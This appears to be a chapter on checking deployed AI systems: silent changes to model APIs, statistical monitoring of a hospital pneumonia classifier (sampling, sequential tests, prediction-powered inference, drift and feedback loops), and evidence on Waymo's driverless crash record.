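A system might fail even if every component is sound. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares each photograph with photographs of good products. They then replaced the program that shrinks the photographs with a better one that smooths out jagged detail. The detector had relied on fine detail that the new program removed, so the share of defects missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent, which tests of either part alone would not have predicted.

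*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports a similar problem with chest X-rays. The researchers built classifiers for 13 medical findings on each of nine public *encoders*, the components that turn images into numbers. The classifiers' AUROC, a measure of how well they separate positive from negative cases, did not differ significantly by race for any encoder. But when every patient had the same alarm threshold, the rate of false alarms differed significantly by race for 12 or 13 of the findings. Classifiers built on an untrained encoder with random weights also showed a difference, of about 9 percentage points, so an audit of the encoder alone would have missed the cause.

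### Models that change without notice

Many organisations never receive their component's files. They send requests to a model on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change it at any time. Users of the social network X experienced this three times in 2025, when someone deployed altered standing instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

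Chauvin and colleagues also looked for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 *endpoints*, the addresses at which companies offer particular models, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Because these probabilities fluctuate a little even when the model stays the same, the researchers compared averages over successive days and counted a change only when the shift was far larger than usual.

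The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models whose weights are public. A buyer could have audited the published files and then received answers from a different system. The method can't distinguish new weights from new software or hardware, and no provider confirmed a change. Two declined to give details, and one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

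Hourly checks of this kind cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through a large gateway service returned the probabilities these checks need. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for inputs where a tiny change in the model greatly changes the output, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods.

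An alarm from either method means an earlier audit or test may no longer apply, but it doesn't show whether the model has become better or worse. To find out, the buyer has to rerun its own labelled cases. Câmara recommends repeating an audit whenever the route to a model changes, even if the model's name stays the same, because many of the protections users notice are in filters outside the model.

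## Measuring performance while the system is in use

After the hospital starts using the pneumonia classifier, the hospital's patients, equipment and staff will keep changing, and the seller may change the software. The hospital therefore needs recent cases to measure how often the classifier is currently wrong. How well it can do this depends mainly on whether anyone establishes the correct diagnoses for those cases.

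### Reviewing a sample of cases

Suppose the classifier disagreed with radiologists on 5 per cent of X-rays in the hospital's own test. Each week, radiologists re-read 200 randomly chosen X-rays without seeing the software's output, and the hospital counts the disagreements. Even if nothing has changed, the weekly figure will vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 1.54 percentage points.

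The hospital sets an alarm at two standard errors above the baseline, or about 8.1 per cent, so it goes off at 17 errors in a week. If the true error rate rises to 8 per cent, the radiologists will find an average of 16 errors a week, and the alarm will go off in a little less than half of weeks. Pooling four weeks of reviews gives 800 cases and halves the standard error, which lowers the threshold to just over 6.5 per cent, or 53 errors. The alarm will then catch the rise about 94 per cent of the time, but only after a month of reviews.

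Waiting for labels can add to the delay. A radiologist can re-read an X-ray the same day, but a hospital that predicts which patients will return within 30 days has to wait 30 days to check each prediction.

The hospital also has to decide which cases to review. To test the claim that the software flags 90 of every 100 pneumonias, it has to estimate how many the software misses, and misses are rare. A department that takes 700 X-rays a week, 5 per cent of them with pneumonia, will see about 35 cases. If the software just meets the claim, it will miss three or four of them. Doctors will check the flagged X-rays anyway, so the hospital can spend its 200 reviews on the 600 or so that the software passed as clear. The reviewers will then find about one missed pneumonia a week, and each one represents about three among all the X-rays passed as clear. Even with this plan, the hospital needs months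 to learn whether the software still meets the claim.

A steady score on one measure can hide a decline in another. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* studied a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on data from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranked patients, rose slightly from 0.860 to 0.875, but its average error in forecasting daily bed demand rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

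### False alarms from repeated looks

If the weekly alarm is set at 17 errors, a classifier that is still wrong 5 per cent of the time has a 2.4 per cent chance of triggering it each week. Over a year of weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70 per cent. Staff who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

The hospital could divide the permitted yearly risk of a false alarm among the weeks. To keep that yearly risk below 5 per cent, it would need to wait for 22 errors in a single week before raising an alarm. A classifier whose error rate had risen to 8 per cent would make that many errors only about one week in twelve. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) explains that simple corrections like this are often too cautious because they ignore the dependence between successive tests when each test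 reuses earlier data.

A *sequential test* keeps all the evidence and controls the total risk of a false alarm, however often somebody looks. One version computes an upper limit on the baseline error rate and, after each new batch of cases, a lower limit on the average error rate since deployment. The alarm goes off when

lower limit on the average so far > upper limit on the baseline + tolerated increase.

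An ordinary confidence limit has a small chance of being wrong each time someone computes it. Here each lower limit is lower than an ordinary one would be, so the chance that *any* of them is ever wrong is small. The hospital can therefore check the results every day and stop when it likes.

However, the average since deployment responds slowly after a long good record. If the classifier had an error rate of 5 per cent for 100 weeks and then 8 per cent, the average would take another 50 weeks to reach 6 per cent, even with perfect measurements. A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, is an older method from factory quality control that avoids this problem. It adds up the errors beyond an allowance, starting from every possible past date, and uses the largest total:

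chart value = max over starting weeks s of Σ (errors in week i − allowance), summed from i = s to now.

If the allowance is 13 errors a week, the total tends to fall by three a week when the classifier's error rate is 5 per cent and to rise by three a week when it is 8 per cent. The total can start from the week when performance changed, so earlier good weeks do not dilute it. The hospital chooses the alarm level so that a false alarm is unlikely over a fixed period, such as a year.

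### Combining human and automatic labels

Human labels are expensive, but another model can judge thousands of cases cheaply. If the hospital simply trusted those judgements, any bias in them would become a bias in the measured error rate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to use automatic labels without trusting them. People label a small random sample, which shows how far the automatic labels are off, and the hospital corrects the larger count accordingly. In the version that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives for evaluation, the estimate is

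error rate = λ × G + (H − λ × g).

G is the system's error rate on the unreviewed cases, as measured by the automatic grader. On the reviewed cases, H is the error rate measured by people and g is the rate measured by the grader. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the estimate relies on the grader. Suppose λ is 1 and the grader finds errors in 7 per cent of 2,000 unreviewed X-rays. On the 200 reviewed X-rays, people find errors in 8 per cent and the grader in 6 per cent. The grader appears to underestimate the error rate by 2 percentage points, so the estimate is 7 + 2 = 9 per cent.

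For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the grader is bad. A good grader makes it more precise. If the true error rate is 8 per cent, 200 human labels alone give a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. Suppose the grader's labels match human labels in 97 per cent of cases, and its mistakes are split evenly between counting correct readings as errors and missing real errors. Adding its labels for 2,000 more X-rays then cuts the standard error to 1.4 points. The hospital would need about 390 human labels to reach the same precision without the grader.

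With a grader that agrees on only 90 per cent of cases, the standard error would be 2.3 points, which is worse than ignoring the grader altogether. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing λ from the data. The best value is

λ = covariance of human and automatic scores / ((1 + n/N) × variance of automatic scores),

where n is the number of reviewed cases and N the number of unreviewed ones. For the worse grader λ is about 0.3, which brings the standard error down to 1.8 points. So a poor grader does little harm but saves hardly any human work. The real danger is to count automatic labels as if people had supplied them. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), researchers who do this when planning a study overestimate their chance of detecting an effect and collect too few cases.

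Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined this estimate with a sequential test. At each step their monitor received one case with a true label and 15 without. In one experiment they gradually added noise to a classifier's images, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. In another experiment they gave a language model harder questions from step 200, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only monitor did so at about step 530.

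The automatic labels helped, but both monitors were slow because they had only one true label per step. Zhang and colleagues also accepted a 25 per cent risk of a false alarm. A hospital that wanted a lower risk would have to wait longer or pay for more labels.

### Drift in the inputs

Many organisations get no labels for weeks, or ever. They can still check whether the inputs have changed. A typical *drift test* turns each X-ray into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the average for 200 old images and the average for 200 recent ones. It then shuffles the 400 images into two random groups, measures the distance again, and repeats this 999 times. If hardly any of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation and the test reports drift. (In practice, the program usually transforms the numbers first, so that the averages also reflect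 changes in the spread and shape of the data.)

A drift alarm is evidence of worse performance only if the changes it detects are ones that cause errors. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. Their drift test detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, but the average AUROC of a classifier for 14 chest conditions barely changed. If the hospital had treated the alarm as proof of failure, it might have withdrawn a classifier that was working about as well as before.

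In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal numbers of two chest X-ray classifiers without changing any of the outputs. They could do this because the last layer of each classifier combines 1,024 internal numbers into 18 outputs, so some changes to the internal numbers cancel out. A drift test on the internal numbers raised the alarm in all six trials, while a test on five of the outputs raised none.

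They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast. The test on internal signals reported drift in 97 per cent of trials and the test on outputs in 52 per cent. Typically, about 87 per cent of the change in the internal signals had no effect on the five outputs they studied. The change in the classifiers' average output probabilities was the best predictor of how much those probabilities had worsened, but it predicted the loss of AUC poorly. The two classifiers were mediocre on these images, though two better ones showed the same gap between the tests.

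Performance can also fall while the inputs stay the same. Suppose the classifier flags 140 of 1,000 X-rays, and 45 of those patients have pneumonia by the hospital's current standard. The hospital then starts counting only laboratory-confirmed cases, which include 32 of the 45. The share of flags that are correct falls from 32 to 23 per cent, although the X-rays are identical. No test on the images could detect this concept shift, described earlier, because only the correct answers have changed.

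Drift tests also need a lot of data. Kore and colleagues gradually raised the share of men among the patients. With 500 images, their test missed even the largest change they tried. With 4,000, it detected a 40 per cent increase. A large radiology department might take that many X-rays in days, but a small one would need months. The test's sensitivity also varied between age groups for no obvious reason. It detected a 5 per cent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it needed a 30 per cent increase.

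Kore and colleagues still recommend using drift tests to signal when the hospital should pay for new labels. This is a sensible use of a cheap test, as long as the hospital also reviews some cases when the test detects no drift.

### Estimating errors without labels

Some methods try to estimate the error rate itself. One uses the probabilities that most classifiers attach to their answers. If a classifier gives 100 answers with 95 per cent confidence each, the method estimates that about five are wrong. This works only if the confidence remains *calibrated* on the new cases, meaning that answers given with 95 per cent confidence are still right 95 per cent of the time.

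Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that deep networks tend to be overconfident, often more so when one class, such as pneumonia, is much rarer than another. They correct this by adjusting the confidence separately for each class, but the adjustment may no longer fit after conditions change. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiment, a monitor that used no new labels and depended on assumptions of this kind never raised an alarm.

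Another method reweights old labelled cases to resemble the current patients. Suppose the classifier was wrong on 4 per cent of younger patients and 9 per cent of older ones, and the share of older patients has risen from 20 to 40 per cent. The expected error rate then rises from 5 to 6 per cent. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this method assumes the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed. The calculation would therefore miss any errors caused by the new laboratory standard.

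A developer can also train a second model to predict where the first will go wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses these predictions in a sequential test that checks for a rise in the share of cases with high predicted error. The second model must recognise errors in conditions it was not trained on. Badea and colleagues built simple error predictors for their X-ray classifiers, but these explained only 6 and 8 per cent of the variation in error. They consider this a weak version of the method and not a fair test of it.

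*Agreement between models* is another substitute for labels. If two models give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one is wrong, so a rise in disagreement is a warning sign. But agreement is reassuring only if the models rarely make the same mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues' second experiment shows why this can't be assumed. They kept questions that one Qwen model had got wrong, and performance fell when another Qwen model answered them. Comparing the two models would have missed every question on which both gave the same wrong answer. Models trained on the same data may share faults, such as the COVID-19 classifiers' reliance on the source of an X-ray.

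*User feedback*, such as complaints or a thumbs-down button, costs little and may reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. To estimate an error rate from it, the organisation must assume that users notice errors and report a steady share of them. But users cannot easily notice a missing warning. Epic's first sepsis model gave no alert for two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so doctors had nothing to mark as wrong. Researchers found those failures by comparing the model's scores with patients' records. The number of complaints also depends on how many people use the system and how easy it is to complain, so it may rise even if accuracy hasn't changed.

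*AI graders* are common for language models because there is seldom a later outcome to check their answers against. An organisation gives another model the question, the answer and some instructions, and asks whether the answer is acceptable. The results are only as good as the grader's agreement with competent people on the organisation's own cases. Zhang and colleagues tried five graders in the language-model experiment. When they relied fully on the weakest one, correcting it with human labels, the alarm came at step 528 on average, hardly sooner than with human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 it came at step 461. Without the human labels, they could not have known which graders were better.

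None of these methods can replace human labels, because checking each method's assumption requires such labels. The methods are more useful for deciding when to collect labels and which cases to review.

### Outcomes recorded for only some patients

Using a system can affect which of its predictions the organisation can later check. A bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it grants the loan. In medicine, statisticians call this problem *verification bias*. It occurs when a test result influences which patients get the definitive examination.

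Suppose the hospital orders a laboratory test for every patient the classifier flags and for one in ten of the others. Among 1,000 patients, 50 have pneumonia. If the classifier flags 45 of them, the laboratory confirms all 45 and finds, on average, half a case among the five the classifier missed. The classifier's sensitivity is 90 per cent but appears to be 99 per cent. If its sensitivity falls to 60 per cent, it flags 30 cases and misses 20, of which the laboratory finds two. The apparent sensitivity is then 30/32, or 94 per cent, and the hospital would conclude that the software still meets its claim.

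If the hospital chose the one in ten at random, it can correct the figure by counting each missed case it finds as ten. That gives 30/(30 + 20), the true 60 per cent. But if doctors test the unflagged patients who look sickest, missed cases are more likely to turn up among those tested, and counting each as ten will overestimate how many were missed. The hospital therefore needs to assign some tests at random.

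### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good warning can also change the outcome it predicts. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) discuss software that predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high risk may arrange a follow-up appointment after five days, which may prevent the readmission.

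Suppose software rates 100 patients as high risk, 40 of whom would return to hospital without help, and 100 as low risk, 10 of whom would return. Its AUC is 0.70. If doctors then arrange appointments for the high-risk group and only 20 of them return, half as many warnings appear to be right and the AUC falls to 0.60. A manager who looked only at the AUC might switch the software off, even though it is no worse at identifying which patients need help and has kept 20 of them out of hospital.

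The opposite mistake is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. To spare patients needless side effects, a hospital uses a model to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

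Suppose that, when everyone gets treatment, 60 per cent of patients with slow tumours and 40 per cent of those with fast tumours survive six months. If patients with fast tumours go untreated because of the model's predictions, their survival falls to 20 per cent. Using the model has then caused extra deaths, but if the two groups are equally large, its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because more of the patients it predicted would die now do.

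Calibration can also be a misleading measure of performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved, for a simple case with two groups of patients and one treatment, that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for choosing treatment. If its predictions remain exactly right, either they didn't change anyone's treatment or the changes made no difference to outcomes. Real treatment policies are more complicated than this case, but the result shows that stable accuracy can't be the only aim of monitoring.

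The altered outcomes also enter the data that developers use for the next version. If a warning saves a patient with dangerous signs, the records show a patient with those signs who survived. I.M. Matters (2023) reports a simulation of this effect using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. A model that predicted death lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity after one retraining on records that its own use had altered. Retraining a system whenever its performance appears to decline may therefore make it worse.

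### Comparison groups and withheld warnings

To measure a warning's accuracy, the hospital needs to know what happens to similar patients when nobody acts on it. In the readmission example, it could assign some follow-up appointments at random. If a patient had a one-in-five chance of getting no appointment and got none, the hospital counts that patient's outcome five times, so that it also represents similar patients who got one. Without randomisation, the hospital can estimate these chances from doctors' past decisions, but it must assume that it has recorded everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The method also fails if some patients always get an appointment, which is more likely when doctors trust the software.

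Feng and colleagues simulated six ways of monitoring the readmission model and a naive one that ignored the effect of appointments. From the 500th patient onwards, they changed patients' real risks so that the model's predictions became less accurate. They varied who was affected and by how much, which gave 12 situations. They set each alarm to have a 10 per cent chance of going off falsely over 4,000 patients.

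The naive monitor was the fastest when the whole population changed, partly because the appointments had already lowered the share of correct warnings before anything went wrong, but it was among the slowest in other situations. Randomising appointments helped when the decline affected patients who had them, but slowed detection when it affected patients who did not, because randomisation left fewer of those patients to observe. The best of the monitors that allowed for treatment checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients, given the treatment each patient received. It worked about as well without randomisation, as long as the hospital had recorded the reasons for doctors' decisions. An earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), also recommends comparing similar patients in this way and warns that ignoring treatment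 can increase false alarms.

A randomised trial can measure whether patients do better, which matters most. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warns doctors about hospital patients at high risk of death. The researchers randomly assigned 15,965 patients of 39 doctors to two groups, and the doctors received warnings only for patients in one group. According to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, 3.6 per cent of patients in the warning group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. Most of the benefit was among patients the software had classed as high-risk, whose death rate was about 31 per cent lower with the warnings.

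The patients without warnings also provide a fair test of the predictions. In the warning group, some high-risk patients survived because of the warning, so comparing predictions with deaths in that group alone would have made the software look less accurate than it was.

Once a trial has shown a benefit, continuing to withhold warnings would harm patients. At the trial's rates, withholding them from 1,000 more patients would mean about seven more deaths. A hospital might still withhold a few warnings where the stakes are low, or compare wards that get the software early with wards that get it later. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer trials that randomly assign the software to some caregivers and not others. They consider simple before-and-after comparisons of outcomes weak because other things change at the same time.

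### The case for formal monitoring

Few organisations do any of this systematically. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They describe current practice as clinicians manually checking average scores from time to time, and argue that a patient may come to harm before anyone notices a decline.

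Dolin and colleagues propose replacing this with formal tests with known error rates. The hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a margin fixed beforehand, and then looks for the affected groups of patients. Dolin and colleagues prefer this to systems that keep retraining themselves, which need frequent labels and leave regulators without a fixed version to examine. They also prefer it to two other statistical approaches. One requires good prior estimates of how often changes occur, and the other tends to react only after performance has fallen.

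The proposal would clearly improve on occasional checks, but other research raises doubts about parts of it. Badea and colleagues' experiments suggest that the first step will often raise alarms about harmless changes. That step could also miss a change in which answers are correct unless the hospital collects labels for it too, and Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that labels are scarce. Van Amsterdam and colleagues make the more basic objection that monitoring plans, including those of American and European regulators, concentrate on predictive accuracy when they should follow treatment decisions and patients' outcomes. Dolin and colleagues agree that hospitals should also track outcomes, but their framework does not cover outcome tracking, language models or other generative systems.

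Their tests also start from the assumption that the system is working, and raise an alarm only if the data show otherwise. With few labels, such a test will usually raise no alarm whether or not performance has fallen, just as the weekly alarm did not go off more than half the time. To support a performance claim, the hospital should instead require evidence that the system works, by computing an upper limit on its current error rate. If reviewers find 10 errors in 200 recent cases, the 95 per cent upper limit is just over 8 per cent. The hospital could not claim an error rate below 6 per cent on that evidence, even though no alarm had gone off.

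There is less agreement about what to measure for language models and agents. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, and found that organisations lacked trusted standards for monitoring. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know what their organisation was supposed to do after detecting a problem, or which AI services its staff were using on personal accounts. Reviewers also need to read real conversations to judge the answers, but those conversations may contain private information that the organisation has promised not to inspect.

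## Track records and rare failures

The hospital can check its claim about the pneumonia classifier with a few thousand X-rays, because pneumonia is common and the claim allows one miss in ten. Some failures are so rare that a system may run for years without one. American driving causes roughly one death per 100 million miles, and a car driven day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 450 years to cover that distance. Driverless cars are a good test case for what a track record can prove about such failures, because companies must report crashes and one also publishes its mileage.

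### How far a car must drive without a death

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety by driving alone. Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Their method is the zero-error bound, with miles in place of test cases. To show with confidence C that the chance of a death in any one mile is no higher than F, a fleet must drive n miles without a death, where

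(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars fail at most 1.09 times per 100 million miles, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

By the same reasoning, a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even a car with a true death rate 80 per cent below the human rate would have only a 55 per cent chance of passing the test by covering 275 million miles without a death.

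Small improvements take much longer to prove. If a car's death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet needs to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the difference. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same improvement in the injury rate takes 161 million miles. The human rate may also change during such a long trial. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and a car that only matched that rate would have had a much higher death rate than human drivers did in 2013.

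### Earlier arguments about software

Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of this problem because they wanted less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, showing this would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single copy of the software.

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that no known method could solve this problem. Some engineers hoped to run several separately written versions of a program together, expecting that they would rarely all fail at once. Butler and Finelli replied that nobody could assume the versions failed independently, since different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Measuring how often the versions failed together would take as long as testing the whole system.

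Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean record entitles anyone to believe. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, treating all rates as equally likely, and then sees it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in a million of lasting a billion.

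Assessors usually have some opinion already, because they know how the developer built and tested the system. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes this objection to Kalra and Paddock's method. Its writer points out that nobody would put a car on the road without extensive precautions, and would rather calculate how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

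A simple example shows how this works. Suppose simulations, track tests and analysis of the design justify 90 per cent confidence that a car has one tenth of the human death rate, H. Otherwise, it is no better than a human driver. After n miles without a death,

odds that the car is no better = (0.1 / 0.9) × e^(−Hn) / e^(−0.1Hn) = (1/9) × e^(−0.9Hn).

For 95 per cent confidence that the car is safer, these odds must fall to 1 to 19. That takes about 76 million miles, compared with 275 million for an assessor who considers only the mileage. But a death is ten times as likely with the worse car, so one death would multiply the odds by ten. Confidence would drop to about 66 per cent, and the fleet would need another 235 million miles without a death to restore it.

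The number of miles the fleet needs depends heavily on the initial confidence. It needs about 300 million miles if that confidence is 50 per cent, and none if it is 95 per cent. The Bayesian method therefore makes pre-release evidence more important, and somebody has to justify the 90 per cent figure.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of the human drivers in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results justify some initial confidence. But the simulation contained only crashes that human drivers had caused, and a driverless car may fail in ways that people rarely do.

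### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
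| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

This amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Serious crashes are rarer, but the difference is still clear. There were about three, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark.

To build the benchmark, Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of total mileage, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, to match how it counts its own cars. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

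The company then raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that the police never hear about. Finally, it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

Waymo still can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, although human crash rates are generally higher late at night. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person.

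The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers (95 per cent interval, 60 to 75 per cent). Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent below the human rate.

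For San Francisco, Waymo's analysis used a benchmark human injury rate of 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS researchers used 1.27. The IIHS figure covers different years and a wider region that includes Oakland, and it does not add unreported crashes. Even against this lower benchmark, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was 76 per cent below the human rate, compared with 90 per cent in Waymo's analysis. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers is therefore strong, though the exact percentage depends on the benchmark.

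Insurance claims, which don't depend on police records, show a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than among human drivers generally.

Part of the injury difference arises because driverless cars often travel empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless cars from several companies with human-driven ones in fairly severe crashes. Somebody was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones. Among occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty cars can't explain Waymo's advantage in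 airbag deployments, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

This evidence does not establish whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo's mileage is close to 275 million, but the calculation behind that figure assumes no deaths, and its benchmark covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

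Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Over the same period and in the same areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1.1 in 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. By this benchmark, the distance needed without a fatal crash is about 136 million miles, which is half of Kalra and Paddock's figure only because the researchers count different things in different places.

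### Faults hidden by an average

All of Waymo's published comparisons are for surface streets. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". A widely shared video showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic.

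Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had now halted its freeway rides in California twice that year.

No one could have predicted this from the 82 per cent figure. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. The figure also counts only crashes, so it doesn't change when a car enters a closed lane without hitting anything, however dangerous the manoeuvre.

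An average can conceal a dangerous condition even when the data include it. If Waymo had ten times its usual rate of injury crashes in a condition that made up 1 per cent of its miles, its overall rate would rise by only 9 per cent, and its advantage over human drivers would shrink from 82 to about 80 per cent. A passenger who travelled only in that condition would have no advantage at all.

Waymo's own breakdown by type of crash shows that an average can combine very different results. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against a benchmark of 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against a benchmark of 169, a reduction of only 48 per cent. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

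Breaking down crash rates by group requires enough cases in each group. Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, which gave a rate 19 per cent above the human rate, but the interval ran from 62 per cent below the human rate to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's own analysis covers more than five times the mileage and includes nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark. More driving can answer a question about cyclists within a few years, but it will take much longer for failures that occur once in hundreds of millions of miles.

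### Reports written for regulators

Other companies' records are harder to judge. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, and 10 for Zoox. Neither company published its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

Much of the public information comes from reports that companies must file with regulators. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that such data can be accurate and useful for spotting problems but still not support comparisons between systems. A comparison also requires that the outcome, exposure, driving conditions and reporting method match.

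California's *disengagement* reports are an example of a track record that doesn't directly measure how well a system works. A disengagement occurs when a test car stops driving itself and a person takes over. A company that tells its test drivers to intervene at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if its software is better. Each company also chooses its own test routes, so driving conditions differ. The department that collects the reports describes them as records of each company's activity and does not present them as a ranking.

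Crashes are closer to what the public cares about, but crash counts usually come without the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes since 2021, but it does not require them to report mileage.

Dividing crashes by mileage helps only if the crashes happened during the miles counted. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million automated miles and compares this with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers. However, it counts incidents from several jurisdictions but miles only from California. The incidents also include near misses and software faults that no human driver would report. The paper urges caution about the comparison.

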